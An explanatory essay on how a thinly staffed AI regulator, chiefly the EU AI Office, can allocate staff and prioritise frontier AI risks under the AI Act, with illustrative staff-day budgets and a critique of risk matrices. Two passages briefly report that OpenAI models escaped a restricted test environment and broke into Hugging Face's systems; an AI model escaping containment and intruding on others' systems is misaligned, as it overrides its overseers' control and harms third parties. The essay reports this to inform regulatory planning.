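# How an AI regulator with few staff can organise itself and rank risks

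## What an AI regulator has to do, and with how many people

An AI regulator is a public body that checks whether the companies that develop and sell artificial intelligence follow the law. Its hardest subject is frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Agenda Digitale's *Frontier AI in UE, la strada per la sovranità* (2026) explains that the European Commission's industrial policy defines frontier AI in nearly the same way, as a model or system that advances the state of the art. Under both definitions, the models that count as frontier AI change as the technology advances, so a regulator has to supervise newer models than the ones its staff understood when they were hired.

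The main example is the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act). Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand a developer's documents, test its models, order changes and impose fines. About 145 people work there, of whom between 35 and a little over 40 supervise the most advanced models, made by companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

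A body of that size cannot use every power against every company. Its managers have to decide which risks staff should work on and how to group the staff. They can set up specialist divisions, which are permanent units whose members share a discipline or function, such as law or model testing. They can also set up cross-disciplinary units, which put several disciplines under one manager and give them a risk, a company or a case to deal with. If a developer reports that criminals used its model to break into a hospital's computers, a specialist division of testers examines the model and passes its findings to the lawyers' division, and each fits the case in among its other work. In a cross-disciplinary unit, the tester and the lawyer work on the case together under the same manager. A regulator with thousands of staff can have both kinds of unit. One with 36 may have only two people who can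 run a given kind of test, and assigning them to one team leaves another without them.

### Which models and which harms

The AI Act uses a wider category than frontier AI, called general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. These models can do many different tasks, and companies can build them into many products. The legal definition, reproduced in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they go on the market. It also depends on a distinction between models and systems. A model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become an AI system that people can use. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples of GPAI models, whereas ChatGPT is a system.

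Every provider of a GPAI model (the Act's word for the company that puts it on the market) must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers whose models carry systemic risk, which the Act defines as a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, must also assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists examples such as disasters involving nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological material, AI that escapes human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and damage to fundamental rights.

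The law separates the two groups by the computing power used in training. If training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model itself. The legal test therefore changes as the most advanced models improve, while the computing threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it.

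Lawyers disagree about how much the test requires. Any model among the most advanced would qualify on a literal reading, even one with near-perfect safeguards. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) rejects that reading and argues that a model must both have high-impact capabilities and pose a systemic risk as the Act separately defines it. If the stricter reading is right, a developer can contest its model's classification on the facts, and a small regulator's testers and lawyers have to spend time proving that the model qualifies before they supervise it.

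### The work

Much of an AI regulator's job is reading developers' documents on how they tested a model, which dangers they found and what safeguards they added, and judging whether the reasoning holds. Staff also need to test models themselves, because a developer's unchecked account of its own product is weak evidence. They handle incident reports, investigate suspected breaches, prepare fines that can survive a challenge in court, and write guidance for companies on what the law requires in practice.

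Guidance took up much of the AI Office's time early on, although it looks like one of the lighter tasks on this list. The Office oversaw a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that shows GPAI providers how to meet their obligations. Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, complained that only a small team was working on the Code, and that companies had waited months for a template for describing their training data. Voss, a member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, was arguing for more staff, but the complaint illustrates a real constraint, since the people who draft guidance could often be reading safety documents instead.

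Incident and complaint work differs in that the regulator does not choose how much of it arrives. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool for people and businesses, a whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers, and a channel for companies that build on someone else's model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules. The Office cannot pass general-purpose AI (GPAI) cases to national authorities because, as Marcelin explains, the Commission alone enforces the GPAI rules. National authorities handle most AI systems, but even for those systems the national partners were slow to appear. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states.

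### The powers since August 2026

The obligations on GPAI providers took effect in August 2025, but the Office could not compel providers to comply until 2 August 2026. In the intervening year it could only ask and advise. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it spent that year supporting companies, receiving information from them and holding "technical compliance dialogues".

An ordinary case would begin with a request under Article 91 of the Act, which allows the Office to demand technical documentation, reports on a model, summaries of training data and whatever else it needs to check compliance. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a request has to state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. The Office sent its first requests in August 2026. Staff have to draft each request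 and then read the answer, which may be far longer.

The Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 if the documents do not settle the matter, or if the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, issues a "qualified alert" about systemic risk. The evaluators can require access through the programming interface that customers use, or by other technical means, and can ask for source code. The Office may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. Before the evaluation, it may hold a "structured dialogue" in which the developer explains its tests and safeguards.

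When the Office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, Article 93 lets it require the provider to comply or to reduce the risk and, in the extreme case, to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding before it closes the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. Accepting commitments takes less work, which suits a short-staffed regulator, although somebody then has to check that the company keeps its promises.

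Article 101 backs all of this with the power to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3 per cent at more than €9 billion. Christoph also gives a lower ceiling, 1 per cent or €7.5 million, for providers that withhold information or refuse access. That appears to be a mistake, because Article 101 applies the 3 per cent ceiling to those failures too. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which draws on reporting by Politico, describes it the same way. The higher ceiling matters to a regulator with few testers because the threat of a large fine makes developers hand over evidence that the regulator could not gather by itself.

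These powers do not clearly cover testing before a model's release, when some of the worst accidents happen. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Act generally exempts such testing, so the break-in fell into a legal grey area, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarising a New York Times investigation. Staff can spend many days on such an incident before they know whether they have the authority to act.

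### What the Digital Omnibus added

While the Office was preparing to enforce the GPAI rules, EU lawmakers gave it a second job through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. The Commission proposed the package in November 2025, and Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (2026) reported that the Council had formally adopted it. Under the amended Act, the AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying GPAI model, such as a chatbot that a developer runs on its own model. It also supervises AI systems inside the very large online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

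In its proposal, published by the Council of the EU, the Commission wrote of centralising oversight of "a large number of AI systems". The Office must now check, for the systems in its charge, whether chatbots tell users that they are talking to a machine, whether providers mark AI-generated content, and whether anyone is breaking the Act's bans, for example on systems that exploit vulnerable people. This work needs lawyers and investigators who can deal with large numbers of fairly ordinary products, rather than the skills needed to test a model for help with biological weapons.

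In November 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that the Commission planned to hire 53 people for the extra work of centralised enforcement and running a regulatory sandbox. A sandbox lets companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.

### How many people the AI Office has

Published staff figures for the Office range from 35 to 145, mostly because they cover different groups at different times.

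The largest figures count the whole Office, including people who work on innovation policy and international relations. Voss gave a total of about 85 in December 2024. The European Commission's page on the Office gives more than 125, a figure that *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) dates to late 2025 and compares with a goal of 140 full-time posts. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said in a parliamentary answer that the total had passed 140 by June 2026, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In August a Commission official told a Swedish outlet that the total was about 145, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*.

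About half of those people enforce the AI Act. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) gives a combined staff of 71 for two of the Office's six units, which cover regulation and compliance and the safety of the most advanced models. Voss counted around 30 people working on the Act's implementation at the end of 2024. The two counts may not include exactly the same roles, but enforcement staff have probably more than doubled in under two years.

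The size of the safety unit alone is less certain. Virkkunen said in the June answer that it had "over 40" people, most of them with technical backgrounds. A month later Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported 36, and tportal reported 37 officials. Dagens PS cited a researcher's estimate of around 35, and Uuk quotes a New York Times figure of about 40 from late September. Some counts probably include temporary staff, secondees or people about to start, while others do not. A sudden loss of staff in July is possible but unlikely. The compliance unit has 35 people if the safety unit has 36, and 30 if the safety unit has 41.

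The Commission expects to add about 40 positions to the two units during 2027, according to Politis. If it fills every post and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people. That is a large increase, but 40 is fewer than the 53 positions the Commission had wanted for the Omnibus work and the sandbox. If most of the new staff work on chatbots and online platforms, the supervision of frontier models may gain little.

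### How many it may need

The think tank Pour Demain found the EU AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate, as Christoph reports, and recommended at least 160 people for the supervision of GPAI models alone by 2030. This figure has caused some confusion because Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* also discussed a figure of 160 in 2025, but for the total size of the Office, and argued that even this might be too small. Pour Demain's recommendation would more than quadruple the 36 people in Stan's count, or slightly more than double the 71 in both enforcement units. Measured from the 71, the posts planned for 2027 would still leave a shortfall of about 49. The fair comparison lies somewhere between the two, because the compliance unit also works on GPAI rules but has other duties.

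According to Dagens PS, the work will probably require more than 150 staff. Voss asked for more than 200 in the two enforcement units by the end of 2025, basing the figure on the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, which was due to reach 200 by then.

The DSA team is the obvious comparison, because it too sits in the Commission and supervises a fairly small set of very large technology companies. Steger and Khan (2025), in *DSA recruitment drive setting the stage for a powerful Brussels censorship machine*, give its size as 100 people in 2024 and 150 in January 2025, with 200 planned for the end of that year. Both are members of the European Parliament hostile to the DSA, but they took the 150 from the Commission. Christoph argues that the DSA team also had an advantage in experience, since it could draw on years of enforcing competition law. The team opened a case against X within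 months of the rules taking effect in August 2023, and cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. None of these early cases led to a fine within the first year.

That record is useful evidence that a team two or three times the size of the AI Office's safety unit could open several large cases quickly but would finish them slowly. It is weaker evidence that the AI Office needs 200 people, because examining a platform's content moderation takes different skills from examining a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, and Voss reached the number by analogy, without adding up tasks. Staff are also only part of the cost. DSA enforcement cost €50.11 million in one reporting period, of which €15.23 million went on staff, according to Commission accounts reproduced by EU Monitor. The other 70 per cent went on operations and administration. By comparison, the whole AI Office has €46.5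 million in funding, according to Transformer. Two regulators with the same number of employees can have very different capacities if only one has money for computing, data and outside help.

### How many developers and models there are to supervise

A regulator's staff figure means little without the number of companies it supervises. For models above the systemic-risk threshold, accounts of the first months of enforcement name companies but give no official total. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the Code of Practice. Elon Musk's company, which Soares calls X, signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. tportal lists the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and DeepSeek among the companies under the safety unit's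 supervision. These ten names are only a rough guide to the scale, since a company can sign the Code without having a model above the threshold, and others may have crossed it without attracting attention.

The wider group of GPAI providers is larger. In August 2026 the Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined its informal dialogues. The full group also includes companies that had done one or both, so it is larger than the number of companies the Office wrote to.

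There will be more models than developers, because most large developers sell several and replace them often. Models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the number fully under the rules will rise on that date. As long as the computing threshold stays at 10^25 operations, more companies will also cross it as training runs get larger.

### Counting capacity in staff-days

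Managers can turn all this into a budget by counting staff-days (one person's work for one day). The figures below illustrate this with an invented unit of 36 people, a realistic size for a frontier AI team. They do not describe the AI Office's workload.

A year has about 260 weekdays. If each person works 200 of them after leave, public holidays and sickness, 36 people supply 7,200 staff-days a year. Management, recruitment, training and internal meetings take up 1,800 of those days, or 50 per person, which leaves 5,400 for regulatory work.

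Fixed duties take up most of the illustrative unit's 5,400 available staff-days before its managers can choose how to use them. The unit supervises 12 developers and spends 150 days a year on each, reading safety documents, meeting the company and following up on what it promised, which comes to 1,800 days. Receiving and recording incident reports takes 600 days, and legal procedure and reporting to other institutions take 1,000. These duties total 3,400 days, leaving 2,000 days of discretionary time, the staff-days that remain after overheads and legally required tasks.

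Two thousand days is about 28 per cent of the total, and it has to cover most of what the public expects of a regulator. The powers in Articles 91 to 93 are largely optional. The AI Office *may* demand documents or evaluate a model, but no deadline forces it to begin, so these tasks wait when time is short. Suppose, again for illustration, that a thorough independent test of one model takes six people 50 days, or 300 staff-days. The unit could run six such tests a year and have 200 staff-days left for all its other optional work.

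Now double the number of developers to 24 and change nothing else.

| Illustrative staff-days per year | 12 developers | 24 developers | 24 developers and twice the incident intake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 7,200 | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| Overheads | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Supervising developers | 1,800 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Incident intake | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Legal procedure and reporting | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
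| Discretionary time | 2,000 | 200 | −400 |

Discretionary time falls from 2,000 days to 200, which is too little for even one of the 300-day tests. If incident reports double along with the number of developers, the unit has 400 days too few for its fixed duties and starts to miss legal deadlines or skim documents it should read in full.

The same sum works for any number of staff and developers. With *s* people and *n* developers, and the other illustrative figures unchanged, discretionary time is

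150*s* − 150*n* − 1,600.

The 150 in front of *s* is the number of days a person has left, out of 200, after overheads. One developer happens to need the same number of days, so in this example each new developer takes up all the available time of one new employee. To supervise 24 developers and keep its 2,000 free days, the unit would have to grow from 36 people to 48. With 36 people, it would run out of time at the twenty-sixth developer.

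If four of the 36 posts are empty, the illustrative unit loses 11 per cent of its staff but 30 per cent of its discretionary time, which drops to 1,400 days. With all posts filled, a new legal duty that takes 500 of the unit's 7,200 days uses a quarter of its 2,000 discretionary days. Additions like those in the Digital Omnibus can therefore take up more of a small team's discretionary time than their size suggests, unless new posts come with them.

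The least reliable figure in the budget is the 150 days per developer, because companies need different amounts of attention. Christoph notes that the Commission has told companies that have not signed the Code to expect more requests for information. Those requests also take up the Commission's staff time. Release schedules matter just as much. If a developer releases four major models a year instead of one, the regulator has fewer than 38 days for each, including the time it takes to read the documents. A regulator that records the hours its staff spend on each company can replace the 150 days with a measured figure after a year or so.

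## Drawing up a map of frontier AI risks

The managers of the illustrative 36-person unit have 2,000 staff-days a year to use as they choose, which is far too few to study every AI risk. So they need a risk map, a written list of risks that sets out how each could cause harm, who could cause it and what the regulator can do about it. Developers already assess their own models one at a time, but a regulator's map covers all developers and can show, for instance, that four companies rely on the same weak safeguard.

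### From the legal mandate to possible actions

Staff begin with the legal mandate because it determines which harms they have to prevent. For the AI Office, this is the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, divides systemic risk into risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Some mandates are too long to use directly. In the mid-2000s the Dutch environmental regulator, VROM, had more than 270 statutory tasks, which it condensed into four types of harm (Baldwin and Black, 2016, *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation*).

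The next task is to list harms as things that happen to people. "A hospital cancels operations because criminals have locked its records" is a more useful entry than "cyberattacks" because staff can trace it back to its causes. The list should include harms that the regulator has no power to prevent, because otherwise nobody will notice the gap in the law.

For each harm, staff trace the path from something a model can do to the injury or loss that results. Developers that sign the Code do this for their own models. They write risk scenarios, model the steps that could lead to each one, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The Code separates a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (the tools, computing power and access that people give it). This helps staff see where the danger comes from, since a model that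 can write malicious code but almost always refuses needs different treatment from one that agrees. A regulator can take these paths from developers' reports and compare them. If one company's path includes a step that its rivals left out, staff can ask the rivals about it.

Staff then note which developers' models could take each step on the path and which safeguards might stop it. They record the evidence, its date and what nobody has yet measured. Finally, they name an action the regulator could take and the legal power it would use, or write that it has no such power. They score the entries only once all of them have the same form.

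### A worked entry: cyberattacks by unskilled people

The Code's cyber offence category includes models that significantly lower the barriers to large-scale attacks. The illustrative unit might write an entry for a person with no computing skills who uses a model to attack a hospital. The path to the attack has five steps.

| Step | Who could stop it | Useful evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
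| The person gets access to a capable model | The developer, by vetting users; nobody, once anyone can download the model | Developers' release plans and account checks | How many people get round the checks |
| The model agrees to help | The developer, by training it to refuse and by filtering requests and answers | Tests in which experts try to defeat the safeguards | Whether safeguards survive months of attempts by many people |
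| The help makes up for the person's lack of skill | The developer, by limiting the model's cyber capabilities | Trials with unskilled people | How much they achieve with the model that they could not achieve without it |
| The attack gets past the hospital's defences | The hospital and its software suppliers | Simulated attacks and investigations of real ones | How far results from test networks apply to defended ones |
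| Patients lose care | The hospital and cybersecurity agencies | Incident reports | Whether AI made the difference |

The regulator should list the developers whose models do best in tests of cyber skill, plus any company that publishes a comparable model for download. The evidence on skill is fairly strong. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) summarises tests in which frontier models found software vulnerabilities, wrote malicious code and, in test networks without active defenders, carried out multi-step attacks on their own. However, the testers were experts. The third step in the table requires what the Code calls "human uplift studies", which compare people's results with and without the model. The Code lists these as one example of a suitable test but does not require them.

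Evidence on the fourth step goes out of date quickly. The World Internet Conference, citing an OpenAI document of 9 July 2026, reports that models could not yet carry out a whole attack on their own against a well-defended target. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that month. How well defended Hugging Face was is debatable, but an entry that repeated the earlier finding without its date would mislead the reader.

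Incident counts are of limited use for mapping frontier risks. The OECD's monitor of media reports recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024, 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. These totals rise when journalists pay more attention. They also cover everything from deepfake fraud to disputed automated decisions, so a regulator cannot use them to estimate how many unskilled attackers used a model.

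In the last part of the entry, staff set out what the unit could do. It could use Article 91 to request each developer's safeguard tests and any uplift studies, which would take far less staff time than the 300 staff-days of the illustrative model test. If the answers were poor, it could evaluate a model under Article 92 and compare the public version with the one that has the fewest safeguards. It could then require stronger safeguards under Article 93. Recalling a model achieves little once thousands of people have downloaded it, so the best time to act on such models is before release, when the regulator's powers are less clear. The unit has no authority over the hospital's defences, so staff should also name the cybersecurity agency that does.

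### What the ready-made lists leave out

Nobody has to start a map from a blank page. The Code requires developers to consider four risks for every model with systemic risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, where a model makes attacks or accidents easier or worse;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation, where someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

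The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter. They took nine months and revised it several times after comments from developers, civil society and other experts. Developers must also look for risks beyond the Code's four, but a risk counts only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage and concentration of power appear only as examples to consider. The first condition excludes harm that an older model could cause just as easily, such as much ordinary fraud. This narrow scope suits a law about the most advanced models, but it makes the Code's four risks a poor guide to which AI harms are worst overall.

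The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is much broader. It collects risks from published frameworks and sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The first version had more than 700 risks, and the review behind it found that even the most thorough single framework missed about 30 per cent of the risks in the whole set, according to MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory. This is a good reason for a regulator not to copy any one list. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories, bringing the total to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The initiative's home page still gives the number of frameworks as 65, which may be the count before that update.

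The repository depends on what people have written, so it may lack a danger that nobody has described. A risk that appears in 40 frameworks may simply be fashionable. The repository is best used to find omissions in the regulator's own map. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) describes a tool that makes this quicker by linking the risks to recorded incidents and laws.

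To learn which risks matter most, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge the 24 MIT subdomains. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, each expert took the risks they knew about and divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. The experts did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

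| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic precautions | Among the Code's four risks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | Largely |
| Competitive dynamics (companies or states racing to release AI) | 16.6% | 7% | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | Largely |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | No |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% | Only as deliberate manipulation |

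The order within this group means little, because average severity ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. The percentages may be too high, because specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to volunteer for such a survey. The ranking also depends on the question asked. Overreliance on AI came twentieth for severity but eighth when the experts named their three greatest concerns.

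The unit also cannot copy the 21 per cent into its cyberattack entry, because that figure is for a category that ranges from states' autonomous weapons to lone amateurs. The largest omission for a regulator is that Saeri and colleagues did not ask how easy each risk is to reduce. Power centralisation and competitive dynamics may deserve their places near the top, but a body that tests models can do little about either, so the map should point to competition authorities or governments instead.

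When judging severity, the World Internet Conference gives more weight to harm that has already happened. It combined model tests, incident records and expert statements, and ranked crime and misuse, false information, and failures in critical systems above catastrophic risks, for which it found limited real-world evidence. It left out military uses. Contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, which all develop models and have an interest in how governments rank the risks.

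An EU regulator would do best to build its map around the Code's four risks, where it has enforcement powers, and use the MIT repository to look for missing risks. The expert rankings are most useful where they differ from the regulator's own view, because staff then have to explain why.

### Why legal categories can miss AI agents

Besides its computing threshold for models, the AI Act sorts systems by intended use and imposes strict duties on "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who gets access to education. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that both methods miss risks from agents, AI systems that carry out long series of actions with little human supervision.

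An agent's danger depends on its tools, its permissions and where it works. People often decide these after training, and sometimes after the product is on sale. Suppose one company lets a model draft emails, while another lets the same model run commands on a hospital's network. The second use is far more dangerous, yet the training computation is identical and the model's provider may have intended neither use. The added risk brings no new legal duties. The companies that make an agent's tools also often count as neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act barely applies to them.

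The objection to intended-use categories has weakened since the Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026. Under the draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses throughout its documents, and a disclaimer alone is not enough if such uses are foreseeable. The Code also calls for testing models with the tools they are likely to have. The objection is therefore strongest for agents that other companies assemble later from parts the original developer never tested together.

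The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had the opposite worry, that the computing threshold would cover too many models. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would cross it within a few years, although they had written the chapter for five to 15 providers. Both criticisms can be right, because training computation is only loosely related to danger. California and New York instead place duties on large developers, which avoids having to classify each model but may overlook a small company with a very capable agent.

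A risk map can partly make up for these weaknesses. Staff can record the tools and permissions each path requires and reopen the entry when a developer gives its model new ones.

### Why regulators notice some risks and overlook others

Even a careful procedure can produce a distorted map. Baldwin and Black studied risk-based regulation, in which a regulator directs its effort according to the risks that firms or activities pose to its objectives. Drawing on earlier research and a decade of interviews, mostly with British regulators, they found that three things influence what regulators notice: their ways of thinking, their operational limits, and political or reputational pressure. The evidence is enough to show that these influences exist, but not how much each one matters.

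A regulator's way of thinking can mislead it, as happened at the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA). In its early years, the FSA drew up a risk map covering individual firms, consumers and the industry, the outside environment, and broader themes. It treated choosing which risks to consider as at least as important as measuring them. Even so, it missed the main danger before the 2008 financial crisis. Like many financial economists, regulators believed they only had to keep each bank sound, so they did not recognise the risk from connections between banks.

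An AI regulator staffed mostly by model testers could make a similar mistake by examining each model alone and ignoring what happens when thousands of agents interact. A quick way to check is to give the draft map and the MIT categories to people from another discipline and ask them to describe a disaster that the map does not cover.

The FSA also had operational limits. It had to supervise banks' financial soundness but had no specific duty to maintain financial stability. Its staff were busy dealing with the mis-selling of financial products to the public and the aftermath of an insurer's collapse, and they spent little time on bank failure, which seemed unlikely.

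Inquiries into two industrial disasters found similar gaps. In December 2005, vapour from a petrol tank exploded at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. The investigators found that nobody in the planning or regulatory system had considered the danger an explosion posed to people living nearby, because no one's mandate covered it. After the disaster at the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand, a royal commission found that the licensing authority had no mandate to consider health and safety when issuing licences. Baldwin and Black also cite both inquiries as evidence that safety inspectors tend to focus on slips and trips, which they see often, and neglect rare explosions.

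Listing harms before powers shows a regulator where its mandate has gaps. It can refer an entry that ends with "no power to act" to a ministry or another regulator that might act. Managers also have to set aside time for rare disasters so that urgent work does not crowd them out. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter saw this problem at the AI Office, where capable staff constantly faced urgent deadlines and nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier. They recommended a foresight unit. The illustrative unit could assign one person to this work half-time, which would take 75 staff-days, or under 4 per cent of its discretionary time.

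Buncefield also shows that two regulators can clash when they map the same danger separately. The Health and Safety Executive gave the site a higher priority than the Environment Agency did, which caused conflict in their joint inspections, and the investigators recommended a common ranking. The AI Office and national authorities could avoid such conflict by sharing their risk map entries for any product they both supervise.

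Political and reputational pressure affects the map because a regulator needs the support of politicians and the public. Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency made unpleasant smells a priority risk because so many people complained about them. This was reasonable, since smells can make a home miserable, but complaints are a poor measure of dangers that people cannot see. The AI Office's complaint tools could distort its priorities if many users report rude chatbots and nobody reports a weak safeguard against biological weapons. VROM dealt with this pressure by making "social impacts" a separate category, which included issues of current political and media interest. An AI regulator can do the same, so that readers can see which risks rank highly because of public concern.

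### When money follows risk

Incentives inside the regulator also distort how it ranks risks. In *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes*, an interview with The Regulatory Review, Julia Black explains that each division is likely to call its own area high-risk because high risks attract resources. Officials also fear having to explain a failure on their watch, which pushes them to rate risks higher.

Suppose four divisions share the unit's 2,000 discretionary days in proportion to how they rate their own risks out of five. Honest ratings of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would give them 800, 600, 400 and 200 days. If the last division claims a 5 and the others stay honest, its share rises from 200 days to about 714. The others then have an incentive to claim a 5 too. If they all do, each division gets 500 days and the ratings no longer affect the result.

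When the Scottish Environment Protection Agency adopted Malcolm Sparrow's method of choosing specific harms and giving each its own project, senior staff chose the first candidates. The agency then looked for better evidence so that it would not favour "pet projects of the loudest shouters". It asked a wide range of managers for suggestions, drew up a list of ten and made officials justify their choices, which left six or seven. Internal politics still influenced the selection, because senior staff spread the projects across the organisation to avoid seeming to favour anyone. Baldwin and Black learned this from interviews with a few of the agency's managers, so it is better evidence of how managers experienced the process than of whether it picked the right problems.

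A small AI regulator can weaken a division's incentive to overstate its risks by having people outside the division rate them before anybody discusses budgets, using the same definitions of harm for every division. It can also ask each division which of its risks it would drop first. This process may overlook small risks, which, as Black points out in The Regulatory Review, can add up to a fairly large impact over time. To protect against this, staff can group similar small risks into one entry and rate their combined effect.

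Managers should also compare the map with the hours staff record. Black recalls a legal services regulator that examined its inspections and found that, in summer, staff spent most of their time inspecting firms by the seaside.

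## Ranking the risks and dividing staff time

A finished risk map may have dozens of entries, and the illustrative unit has only 2,000 discretionary staff-days to spend on them. A risk matrix is a poor way to decide how to divide that time, though many organisations would start with one. The matrix is a grid with probability along one side and severity along the other. Staff rate each risk on both scales, often as low, medium or high, and the cell where the two ratings meet gives its priority. A group can fill in a matrix in an afternoon, and military and national standards have encouraged its use.

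### How a risk matrix can reverse the order

A risk matrix can rank one risk above another that has nearly twice the expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity. In the simplest matrix, probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, and the line between low and high falls at 0.5. A risk with a probability and severity of 0.51 is high on both scales and gets the top rating. A risk that is certain to happen but has a severity of 0.49 is rated one level lower. The expected harm is 0.26 for the first risk and 0.49 for the second.

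Even careful users cannot avoid such errors. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008), found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. In the two-by-two grid above, with risks spread evenly across it, the figure is one pair in eight, because the ratings guarantee the right order only when one risk is in the lowest-rated cell and the other in the highest-rated.

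A single cell can also contain very different risks. Expected harm in the top cell of the simple grid varies fourfold, from about 0.25 to 1. The range is much wider for AI risks. In the expert survey behind the severity rankings above, the highest level of harm began at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a disaster that killed ten million people would get the same rating as one that killed a million.

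Cox also found that matrices can do worse than random choice when the more severe risks are the less likely ones. AI harms probably follow this pattern, since petty fraud is common and attacks with mass casualties are rare. Suppose that for every risk on a list, probability and severity add up to 0.75. A risk with a probability of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 has an expected harm of 0.09, and it gets a middle rating because its probability is above the line. A risk with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 has a higher expected harm, 0.14, but gets the lowest rating. The matrix reverses the order of every pair on the list whose ratings differ, so managers would do better by choosing at random.

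These numbers are artificial, but the problem also arises with matrices in official use. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox, based on a US military standard, in which a matrix ranks two hazards in the wrong order. Both hazards involve environmental damage from leaking fuel.

Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, accepts many of Cox's criticisms of risk matrices but argues that a matrix keeps a workshop on track and starts a discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. That is a fair reason to use one in the first meeting about a risk map, but not to assign staff by the colour of the cells. Even in a perfectly accurate matrix, neither scale measures how much the regulator can do about a risk, which managers also need to know.

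### Harm prevented per staff-day

A better method ranks projects by the harm they would prevent for each staff-day they take. Staff estimate how much each project would reduce the expected harm, then divide that by the staff-days it needs. A project that would barely reduce a huge risk may then rank below one that would halve a moderate risk.

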